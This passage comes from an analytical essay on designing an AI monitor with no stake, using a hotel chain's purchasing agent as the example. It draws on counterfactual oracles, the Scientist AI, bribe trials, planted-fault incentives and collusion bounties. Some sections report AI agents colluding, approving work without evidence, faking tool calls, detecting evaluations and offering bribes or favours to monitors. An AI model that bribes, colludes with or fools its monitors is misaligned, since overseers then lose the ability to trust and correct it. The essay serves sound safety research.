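Another objection is that the design draws too sharp a line between predictors and agents. In a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a critic points out that a system trained to classify chess moves by quality becomes a chess player once someone labels its outputs as moves. A defender answers that the training signal matters more than the label. The defender says training is most likely to produce a powerful agent when the reward depends on distant outcomes, such as a company's share price over several years, and least likely when it depends directly on the answer. By that standard, a monitor scored against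 recorded findings would be near the safe end of the range, and much safer than one scored on the chain's yearly costs. The critic agrees that the difference between predictors and agents is one of degree but expects the safeguards to fail at superhuman levels of ability.

Some also doubt that the Predictor would be good enough to use. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system that can't act can't run experiments, so it will learn causes poorly and fall behind its competitors. A commenter replies that people usually describe causes correctly, so a model can learn a lot about them from text. The objection about experiments matters less for a purchasing monitor, which mostly applies written rules. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anyone would use an untrusted system if its guardrail has to be equally intelligent.

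In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), Iulian Serban, who directs research and development there, calls the Scientist AI the "ideal solution" for monitoring frontier systems. The hotel chain couldn't install one yet, because the 2026 paper sets out what the sorting of records has to achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it, and the design rules out starting from an existing language model. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, says critics fear that the Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter.

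Whether a monitor with nothing to gain or lose is honest depends on the habits it learned in training, and the Scientist AI is an attempt to train the right ones. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes the result as not a sycophant, a schemer or a saint. It could estimate whether an order breaks a rule without caring about the rule.

### An oracle that earns nothing when people listen

Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle allows the model to pursue reward, however strongly, because the developer sets up the reward so that the model never earns any by influencing events.

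An oracle in this sense is an AI that only answers questions. It can still affect the world through its answers, since a trusted forecast that a company will fail may scare off the investors who were keeping it alive. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, deal with this by leaving it to chance whether anyone reads the answer. Usually the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and then people read what it wrote. Occasionally an "erasure" occurs. Nobody sees the answer, and an automated system waits for the true result and scores the oracle against it. The reward is

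$$R = I_E \, S(F, o),$$

where $o$ is the answer, $F$ is the true result, and $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a scoring rule that pays best on average for an honest estimate, such as $-(F-o)^2$. As *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains, the oracle has no incentive to influence the world when people read its answer, and no ability to do so when they don't.

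At the hotel chain, $o$ would be the monitor's estimate of the probability that an order breaks a rule. On a random 5% of orders, software would hide the verdict, a person would review the order from scratch, and the software would compare the two. On the other 95%, the chain would use the verdict and the monitor would earn nothing. If the monitor believes the probability is $p$ but reports $o$, with an erasure rate of $\varepsilon$, it loses on average

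$$L = \varepsilon\,(p - o)^2.$$

If the monitor reports 0.1 for an order that it thinks is 90% likely to break a rule, it loses an expected $0.05 \times 0.8^2 = 0.032$ points. The buying agent can't make up this loss in points, because the monitor's reward is always zero when its verdict helps the agent, and the agent never sees the verdicts that can earn the monitor a reward. For a monitor that wants only this reward, $v$ is zero and $L$ is positive, so no bribe works. But a loss of 0.032 points is a weak safeguard if the monitor also wants something else.

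Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit. For example, a company that would otherwise have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the published forecast was 6. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones, because it had learned to predict what companies would earn if nobody read its forecasts. That is a drawback for an investor, but the hotel chain can mostly ignore it, because reading the verdict doesn't change whether an order has three quotes.

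How well the oracle works depends on how accurately its unread answers are scored. If forged quotes fool the human reviewer, a monitor that recognises the forgery scores higher by predicting that the reviewer will find nothing. The scoring system also has to be secure. Alex Turner, commenting on Wei Dai's post, objects that this recreates the problem the design was supposed to solve, because developers would still have to outwit a system that is looking for weaknesses. Wei Dai replies that a simple comparison with an independently produced answer should be much harder to corrupt than a person's judgement.

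The argument also assumes that the oracle cares only about the current question. Commenters on *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* note that an oracle might want later copies of itself to succeed, and might use an answer that people read to help them. One reply is that most current training methods reward performance within a single episode. But a model could learn to care about what comes later, especially if one real order continues into the next.

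Using several oracles creates further risks. If the chain hid one monitor's verdict and then asked a second copy about the same order, the first would no longer be predicting a world in which nobody hears from a monitor. The chain should therefore hide all the verdicts on an order together. In *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break Oracles*, Armstrong describes a more exotic problem, in which oracles cooperate to bring about a future AI that will reward them all. That AI would be bribing them with the same kind of reward that the design tries to protect, but this would require far more capable systems than ordering linen does.

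Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a more ordinary version. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, people choose a random subset of real cases after the system has answered, label them, and use them for further training. A monitor can't behave well only on the scored orders, because nobody has chosen them yet when it answers. The scored orders are also recent, so the chain no longer depends on a set of old findings. But if people review few orders, the monitor will be slow to learn about new kinds of fault.

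### The monitor's surroundings

Training affects what a monitor wants. The chain can separately limit what anybody is able to do for it, and each limit costs something.

| Measure | Bribe or favour it blocks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No account or tradeable credits | Payments to the monitor, or from it to other agents | It can't pay for a supplier's credit report |
| A fixed work budget that expires with the verdict | Gifts of computing time | Long orders get a shallower check |
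| No memory kept between orders | Promises and favours in instalments | It can't see patterns across orders |
| Output only to the head of purchasing | Bargaining with the buying agent | It can't ask the agent for a missing document |
| Random assignment among different monitors | Favours to a particular monitor in advance | The chain has to maintain and test several monitors |
| Appointment by people who don't run the buying agent | The choice of a lenient monitor, or a threat to replace a strict one | They may know less about purchasing |

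Of these, losing memory probably harms the quality of the work the most. Suppose the agent splits a £9,000 order for towels into two orders of £4,500, each below the £5,000 limit for three quotes. A monitor that sees one order at a time will correctly approve both. A log of past orders without the verdicts would let the monitor notice the split while keeping most of the benefit of a wiped memory.

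A fixed limit of ten minutes per order is more than a towel order needs and too little for a kitchen contract with 300 pages of terms. The chain could set the monitor's time limit based on the order's value and length, and send anything the monitor can't finish to a person. The buying agent should have no influence over the limit.

Restricting the monitor's output weakens its investigations, because auditors often learn something useful by asking about a gap in the records. The chain's own software could request a missing quote with a standard message, so the monitor would get the document without starting a conversation. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, goes further by letting the system choose only from a short list of safe answers. The hotel monitor might have four: approve, missing quote, unapproved supplier, or refer to a person. That leaves almost no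 room for a hidden message, but the head of purchasing wouldn't learn which quote had looked forged. Adding a second monitor would also weaken the restriction, because two short answers that are harmless separately can be harmful together.

Random assignment reduces accuracy when the monitors differ in quality. If three monitors miss 5%, 10% and 30% of faults, drawing one at random misses 15% on average, three times as many as always using the best. The monitors also have to be truly different. Idowu and colleagues warn that developers can copy, slightly alter or restart an AI agent at almost no cost, which makes it hard to say when one agent has become another. The chain should record the model behind each name, for its monitors and for any buying agent it has restricted for breaking the rules.

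The chain's internal audit department could appoint the monitor and pay for it from its own budget. This resembles the Gujarat experiment, in which factories no longer chose their own auditors. The audit staff might not know that kitchen suppliers rarely quote within a week, and could set rules that lead to many pointless objections. They could ask the buying department for advice without giving it a vote on the rules.

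None of these measures changes a preference that training has left in the model, such as a reluctance to get another agent shut down. This is a reason to combine them with a design such as the Scientist AI. *AI Safety* (2026) also treats that design as one of several partly independent controls.

### What would show that a monitor has no stake?

The chain can inspect the monitor's account, permissions and scoring rule directly, but it would have to test for any goals the monitor picked up in training.

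A test could start with 1,600 orders containing known faults and randomly assign 200 to each of eight conditions. The conditions would cover every combination of three factors: whether the buying agent makes an offer, whether the monitor is told that it shares a score with the agent, and whether the monitor remembers earlier dealings. Testing combinations matters because a promise of future favours may work only on a monitor that remembers it.

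Suppose the monitor approves 10% of the faulty orders whether or not it receives an offer. With 800 orders on each side, the uncertainty in the difference between approval rates is about 3 percentage points either way. The trial could rule out an effect on one order in ten, but not on one in fifty. Within a single combination of the other conditions, the uncertainty in the offer's effect is about 6 points.

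The trial also needs to include sound orders, because a monitor might reject every order that came with a bribe. It needs a minimum standard of accuracy too, because a monitor that approved orders at random would be unaffected by bribes.

A result for one kind of offer is weak evidence about another, so the chain would have to cover favours, promises to keep the monitor in service and pleas to spare the agent. It would also have to vary the name of the agent's model.

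Telling a monitor that it shares a score tests how it responds to a description of a reward. To find out whether a training reward has left a stake, the developer would have to train two copies of the same starting model, one on recorded findings and one on a share of the team's score. Both would then check identical orders with no reward on offer. If the copy trained on the team's score approved more faulty orders, the difference would reflect a stake left by its training. This test is much more expensive than changing a prompt, and the developer would need several pairs because a single pair might differ by chance.

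All of this is less convincing if the monitor can tell that it is in a trial. Suppose it would accept 5% of real offers, but recognises 60% of the trial's offers as tests and refuses all of those. The measured acceptance rate will then be 2%. If it recognises every test, the measured rate will be zero. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that models can detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour. Realistic paperwork may not prevent this, because researchers at LawZero have found that models can recognise certain kinds of noise that developers add to the models' internal activity. The researchers discuss whether a model could infer from such noise that it is in training.

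Christiano's method avoids the problem for ordinary accuracy checks, since nothing distinguishes a scored order until the monitor has answered. It can't do the same for bribes, because someone has to write the offer and show it to the monitor. The chain could vary how realistic the offers are, from obvious laboratory exercises to orders in live traffic that software intercepts before they reach a supplier. If the monitor accepts more bribes as the offers become more realistic, the simpler tests underestimated how willing it was to take them. If it never accepts one, it may have no stake, or it may have recognised even the most realistic offers as tests. Accepting a bribe in any of these tests would be much clearer evidence that the monitor has a stake.

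## Would it be better to pay the monitor for finding faults?

A monitor could refuse every bribe in such a trial and still be nearly useless because it hardly reads the orders. Suppose a supplier has put a yearly price rise on page 240 of a kitchen contract. A monitor with no stake gains nothing by reading that far, and if it approves the contract after ten pages, its report will look just like a careful monitor's.

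The best argument against keeping monitors without stakes is that a monitor with nothing to gain from finding faults may not look for them carefully. AI systems don't get bored, but a developer may penalize a model for computing time during training or reward it for quick answers, and careful reading then lowers its score. Even without these incentives, training makes a monitor more careful only if careful monitors score better than careless ones. Economists face the same problem with people, and most of their solutions deliberately give the monitor a stake.

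### Giving the monitor something to gain or lose

In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, Alchian and Demsetz (1972) consider two men who load heavy cargo into a truck together. Nobody can tell from the full truck how hard each man lifted, so both are tempted to slack. The team does better if someone specialises in watching, but the watcher can slack too. Alchian and Demsetz would let her keep whatever is left after she pays everyone else. Catching slackers then raises her own income, so nobody needs to watch her.

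Alchian and Demsetz's monitor is also hard to bribe, like Tirole's supervisor who holds the entire stake. The hotel chain could imitate this arrangement by scoring its monitor on the money the chain has left at the end of the year. The monitor would then have a good reason to read page 240, but also a reason to ignore any rule that costs more than it saves. For example, it might waive the rule requiring a third quote if waiting for one delays an order by a week, even though the chain introduced the rule to prevent favouritism. Alchian and Demsetz's monitor can also hire and dismiss the team, which makes her the owner of the firm, a job few principals would want to give an AI system.

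*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) proposes two less drastic arrangements for inspectors and police officers. The first is to check their conduct and pay them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that dismissal would cost them income. The extra pay can take the form of a bond that officials post when they join. They earn interest on it while in the job and get it back when they retire, but lose it if caught in misconduct. The second arrangement is to give enforcers a share of the compensation that offenders pay to victims.

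A bond has a useful property in the bribe condition. Let $B$ be the bond and $q$ the chance that the principal discovers a false report. If the bond and the bribe are both money, the monitor values each unit of both at $v$, so a bribe works only if

$$v\,k\,G \ge v\,q\,B, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad k\,G \ge q\,B.$$

The required bond doesn't depend on $v$, so the developer doesn't have to estimate how much the monitor cares about money. When $G = 100$, $k = 0.5$ and $q = 0.25$, a bond of more than 200 stops every money bribe. But a bond fails if the monitor doesn't value money at all, or if the agent can offer something other than money. It also requires the monitor to own something it can lose.

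A bond punishes lying, but it encourages careful reading only if the principal can also detect carelessness. That is difficult when faults are rare, because a monitor that approves everything unread will nearly always be right. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, solves this by having the principal occasionally and secretly tell a worker to slack, then pay the monitor for reporting it. The monitor doesn't know which lapses the principal has arranged, so it has to check the work every time.

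Suppose checking an order costs the hotel monitor 0.2 points, and the chain plants a fault in a share $s$ of orders and pays $r$ points for each planted fault the monitor finds. Checking is worthwhile if

$$s\,r \ge 0.2.$$

With a reward of 1 point, the chain has to plant a fault in one order in five, while with a reward of 20 points, one in a hundred is enough. The chain would also have to deduct points for objections to orders it knows are sound, because otherwise the monitor could collect the reward by objecting to everything.

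If the chain pays only for planted faults, the monitor gains nothing from real ones, but it will still report them as long as it can't tell them from planted ones. The buying agent must not know about the planting either, because it could warn the monitor, as the worker who slacks on instruction could in Rahman's scheme. The chain's internal audit department could keep the test secret from the buying agent by altering a quote after the agent has submitted the order, then holding the order back before it reaches a supplier.

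Someone still has to make sure the audit department plants the faults honestly. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) studies a line of guardians who each watch the next, have no ethical motives, and can strike corrupt deals with their neighbours. In this model, monitoring fails unless rewards or punishments are unlimited. Incentives can therefore keep a monitor honest only if someone further up the line is honest for other reasons.

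### Tax collectors on commission

Tax collection in Punjab, Pakistan, provides evidence on what happens when people on flat pay start to earn a share of what they find. According to Harvard Magazine's *Tax Collection and Civil Society*, collectors' salaries depended mostly on experience and education, and many took large bribes to reduce people's tax bills. They had no stake in the revenue, but unlike the proposed monitor, they could accept money.

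Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2015), in *Tax Farming Redux*, randomly assigned 482 property tax units to one of three bonus schemes or to a comparison group. As the International Growth Centre describes them, the first scheme rewarded staff for collecting more than the historical average. The second also depended on taxpayers' satisfaction and the accuracy of assessments. The third combined a fixed payment with a year-end performance bonus.

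After two years, the units with bonuses collected about 10% more revenue than the comparison group, and their revenue had grown 46% faster. The scheme that rewarded revenue alone did best, with about 14% more revenue and 64% faster growth. Khan and colleagues found that taxpayers were not much less satisfied under this scheme than under the other two.

But the bonuses didn't stop the bribery. Most owners in the areas with bonuses paid no more tax than before, and they reported paying higher bribes. The extra revenue came from a small number of properties that collectors began to tax at their true value. Khan and colleagues conclude that the bonuses strengthened collectors' bargaining position. Owners now had to pay either a higher bribe to avoid a new assessment or, if the deal broke down, a much higher tax bill.

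A bonus for correct assessments can prevent a bribe or just make it larger. Suppose a property owner owes 100 in tax, but a collector can undervalue the property so that the owner pays only 20, saving 80. A collector on flat pay risks losing 10 by doing this, so he accepts any bribe above 10. If he would also forfeit a bonus of 24, the bribe must rise to at least 34. The owner still prefers paying that to paying another 80 in tax, so the government gains nothing. The bonus prevents the deal only where bribes are hard to arrange. If just 40% of a payment reaches the collector, for example, the owner would have to spend 85 on the bribe, which is more than the 80 it would save.

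The experiment supports the rival view in one respect, since flat pay had left a lot of tax uncollected. But its results don't separate the effect of collectors working harder from the effect of deals failing. They also show that a reward can be large enough to change a watcher's behaviour and still too small to stop the bribes. A hotel monitor paid on commission would have the same advantage over the buying agent that the collectors had over taxpayers, because its threat to object would be more believable.

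The Gujarat reform is a safer model than the most successful scheme in Punjab, which paid collectors more for larger tax bills. The reform paid auditors for accuracy, so they gained nothing by reporting more pollution than there was.

### A monitor that needs faults

A reward for each fault has another weakness, which Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse with a small game. An agent does either honest or faulty work, and a monitor decides whether to challenge it. Each challenge costs the monitor $a$. It earns $c$ if the work turns out to be faulty and loses $f$ for a false alarm if the work was honest. If a share $h$ of the work is honest, a challenge earns the monitor on average

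$$(1-h)\,c - h\,f - a.$$

When this is positive, the monitor challenges everything and the agent does better to work honestly. When it is negative, the monitor stops and the agent can cut corners. The two balance only where a challenge earns exactly nothing, which happens when

$$h^* = \frac{c-a}{c+f}.$$

With a reward of 1 for a catch, a cost of 0.2 and a penalty of 1 for a false alarm, $h^* = 0.8/2 = 0.4$, so only 40% of the work is honest. If the agent were honest more often than that, the monitor would no longer gain by challenging it.

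| Reward for a catch | Cost of a challenge | Penalty for a false alarm | Honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1 | 89% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1 | 99% |

A larger reward for finding faults helps, but the share of work that is honest never reaches 100% as long as the monitor loses anything by challenging honest work. If there were no faults to find, the monitor would earn no reward for its challenges.

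The agent's penalty doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose the agent gains 10 points by cutting corners and loses 50 if caught. It is indifferent between cutting corners and working honestly when the monitor challenges 20% of its work. If the principal doubles the penalty to 100, the monitor can drop to 10%, and the share of honest work stays at 40%. Economists call this the paradox of penalties. In laboratory experiments with people, higher penalties reduced inspections, but they also deterred offenders more than the theory predicts.

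The simple game treats every challenge to honest work as a false alarm, whereas a real monitor can read an order, find nothing wrong and say so. But a far-sighted monitor might behave worse than the game predicts. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* argues that human enforcers who are paid for each detection can foresee that strict enforcement will reduce their income. Similarly, a hotel monitor on commission might let some of the buying agent's faults continue so that there would be something to catch next month.

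Agarwal and colleagues also trained two copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to play these roles. The agent could write a Python program or decline the task. The monitor could write one test meant to expose a bug, or stay silent. In the main version, software chose one of eight sets of rewards before each of the 80 training rounds, favouring those that had recently worked well for the principal. The table shows how often the agent submitted a wrong program on new problems.

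| Training | Wrong programs |
|---|---|
| None | 61.9% |
| Rewards that changed between rounds | 28.6% |
| One fixed set of rewards and penalties | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Agent trained without a monitor | 62.2% |

The agent improved largely by learning when to decline. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the agent to answer everything, it failed 86% of the tasks it would have declined, compared with 58% of all tasks. On a separate set of programming problems, the agent declined so often that, by the values used in training, the principal would have been better off with the untrained model. Each version was trained only once.

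Every version of the experiment with a monitor rewarded it for catching faults, so the results can't show how a monitor would have done without that reward. They do show that a monitor can stop looking even when each catch is rewarded. Under the fixed set of rewards and penalties, the monitor stayed silent 99.7% of the time at one point in training. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the agent's improvement, which left too little to find. But about 60% of the agent's programs for new problems were still wrong at the end, so faults were still common on those problems.

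The reward table suggests another reason. The monitor lost 1 point for a false alarm and 2 for a test that didn't run, but nothing for staying silent about a bug. If one test in ten didn't run, the monitor would lose an average of 0.2 points per attempt, before counting any bugs it caught. A hotel monitor that loses points for mistaken objections but not for missed faults would have a similar reason to approve everything.

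To discourage the monitor from staying silent about faults, Agarwal and colleagues propose that a judge review every answer the monitor flags and a random share of the rest. As in Christiano's method, the random choice comes after the monitor has answered. Suppose the chain reviews 5% of approved orders and takes away 20 points for each missed fault it finds. The monitor then loses 1 point on average for each fault it knowingly passes, even if it earns nothing for catching faults. Agarwal and colleagues haven't tested this part of their proposal.

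### Rewarding evidence

In the peer verification game, agents earned points for correct verdicts and drifted into approving work without the log they were supposed to read. *PROVE* tries to train that habit out by rewarding the evidence behind a verdict:

| Situation | Training reward |
|---|---|
| The agent has the complete log and judges correctly | 1 |
| The agent has the complete log and judges wrongly | −1 |
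| The agent lacks the complete log and rejects | 0 |
| The agent lacks the complete log and accepts | −1 |

An agent without the log does better by rejecting than by accepting, however reliable its partner is, so there is no need for a fine that grows with the partner's reliability. An agent still earns more by getting the log and judging correctly than by rejecting everything. Software checks whether the log arrived by comparing the messages with the original.

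The training used 192 games of six episodes each and one model, Qwen3.6-27B. In games of ten episodes with new tasks, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. The agents solved their own tasks about as often as before (86.5%, compared with 87.0%). Collusion also stayed between 0% and 1.7% with a reworded rule and with message limits half or twice as long.

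When paired with an untrained agent, a trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent in the same position. This result matters most for a monitor because it means the hotel chain could train its monitor this way without retraining the buying agent.

The trained agents still heard after most rejections that they had been wrong. Some still wrote notes relaxing the rule, but after writing one they accepted without the log in the next episode only 9% of the time, compared with 72% before training. This is encouraging for a monitor that receives complaints from a buying department about delayed orders.

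This reward comes close to giving the monitor a stake only in following the procedure, not in the outcome. The monitor gains nothing from approval itself or from linen arriving on time. Once it has the evidence, however, it gains from being right. That is useful, but it counts as a stake under a strict reading of the fourth condition.

The monitor also gains from receiving the evidence, and in this game the other agent decides whether to send it. Suppose the buying agent promises to send complete quotes for the next nine orders if the monitor approves this one without them. By accepting, the monitor would lose 1 point now but could earn up to 9 from the later quotes. *PROVE* scores each verdict only on its own episode, so training doesn't directly reward such a trade, but a monitor that cared about its total score might still make it. The two agents also share a training reward, because the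 reward for each message is the average of the rewards for both verdicts. The chain can avoid both problems by having its own software fetch the quotes.

The reward gives the monitor less incentive to read what it receives. If 87% of the work is correct, a monitor that accepts the work without opening the log it received earns 0.87 − 0.13 = 0.74 points on average, while a perfect reader earns 1. Reading therefore adds at most 0.26 points, and only 0.02 if 99% of the work is correct.

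The results also suggest that demanding evidence is easier to teach than finding faults in it. In a version of the game where agents could send the whole log, *PROVE*'s figures imply that the trained agents accepted 15 of 28 faulty pieces of work, compared with 18 of 26 for the untrained agents. Some of these acceptances came without a complete log, so careless reading can't explain all of them. Planting faults in the training orders would help. If half the orders were faulty, approving every order unread would earn nothing on average.

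*PROVE* tested one game with pairs of agents. Its method needs a rule that software can check. Software can confirm that an order has three quotes attached, but it can't easily tell whether a supplier's excuse for a late quote is reasonable. The evidence must also come through a channel that the agents can't alter, because forged quotes would earn a hotel monitor the same reward as real ones. *PROVE* notes that agents in the Hugging Face incident faked tool calls in their own transcripts.

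### Bounties for reporting other agents

A principal can reward any agent that exposes a corrupt deal, not only the monitor. Competition authorities already treat companies this way. Idowu and colleagues give the example of the truck manufacturer MAN, which told the European Commission about a cartel it belonged to and escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the other members paid €2.93 billion. They suggest a similar scheme for AI agents, in which the first to report a deal gets the largest reward and later reporters get less.

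With a bounty in place at the hotel chain, the monitor and the buying agent would each have to worry that the other might report a bribe. This weakens the trust that a bribe requires. A bounty does little about tacit habits, since an agent that has come to think two quotes are enough may not realise there is anything to report.

Idowu and colleagues also warn that agents may file false reports against competitors, and that an AI system's account of what happened can be hard to verify. If checking is slow, many accusations at once could overwhelm the people who do it. Agents might also take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards. For example, the buying agent could leave out a quote on cheap towel orders so that the monitor earns a bounty for noticing and appears to the chain to have an excellent record of catching faults. In return, the buying agent would expect the monitor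 to overlook a problem with a kitchen contract.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, try to control false reports with deposits. Every agent pays an honesty deposit when it joins and loses it if the system manager confirms that it colluded. An agent that reports its partners receives their deposits. To file a report, it must put down a second deposit of the same size, which it loses if the manager rejects the accusation. It must also report before the collusion does any damage, so it can't profit from the deal and then collect the reward.

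Liu and colleagues argue that a large enough deposit makes false reports unprofitable. Their own formula doesn't support this, because the reward grows along with the deposit. Suppose an agent falsely accuses $m$ others, each deposit is $D$, and the manager believes the report with probability $p$. The report pays on average if

$$p\,m\,D > (1-p)\,D, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{1}{m+1}.$$

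The size of the deposit doesn't affect whether a false accusation is profitable. Falsely accusing one agent is profitable if the manager believes the report more than half the time, and falsely accusing four is profitable if the manager believes it more than 20% of the time. Protection against false reports therefore depends on how well the manager checks them. Accusing more agents at once makes a false report more tempting unless the manager is also more sceptical of it. Liu and colleagues' simulation included false reports, but the manager rejected all of them, so it didn't test this weakness.

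Liu and colleagues also let three language models choose whether to collude in a simulated workplace where each task paid 100. Without deposits, all three models always colluded. With randomness in their answers turned off, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000, and DeepSeek V3.2 stopped at 2,000, the pay for 20 tasks. Penalties alone worked less well. When the researchers removed the reward for reporting, DeepSeek's collusion rate rose back to 53% at a deposit of 4,000.

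These agents responded to deposits and rewards in a scenario built around gains and losses. That doesn't show that a monitor outside such a scenario would care about losing a deposit. If it did care, the buying agent could offer to replace whatever it lost.

Colluders can also use deposits against the principal by making each other put down money that they forfeit if they talk. Liu and colleagues defend against this by keeping the reporter anonymous, so that the others don't know whom to punish. With ten possible reporters, a guess is right one time in ten. In their simulation, removing anonymity raised DeepSeek's collusion rate from 63% to 85% at a deposit of 1,000. But a secret deal between one monitor and one buying agent has only two parties, so if the monitor reports it, the buying agent will know who talked.
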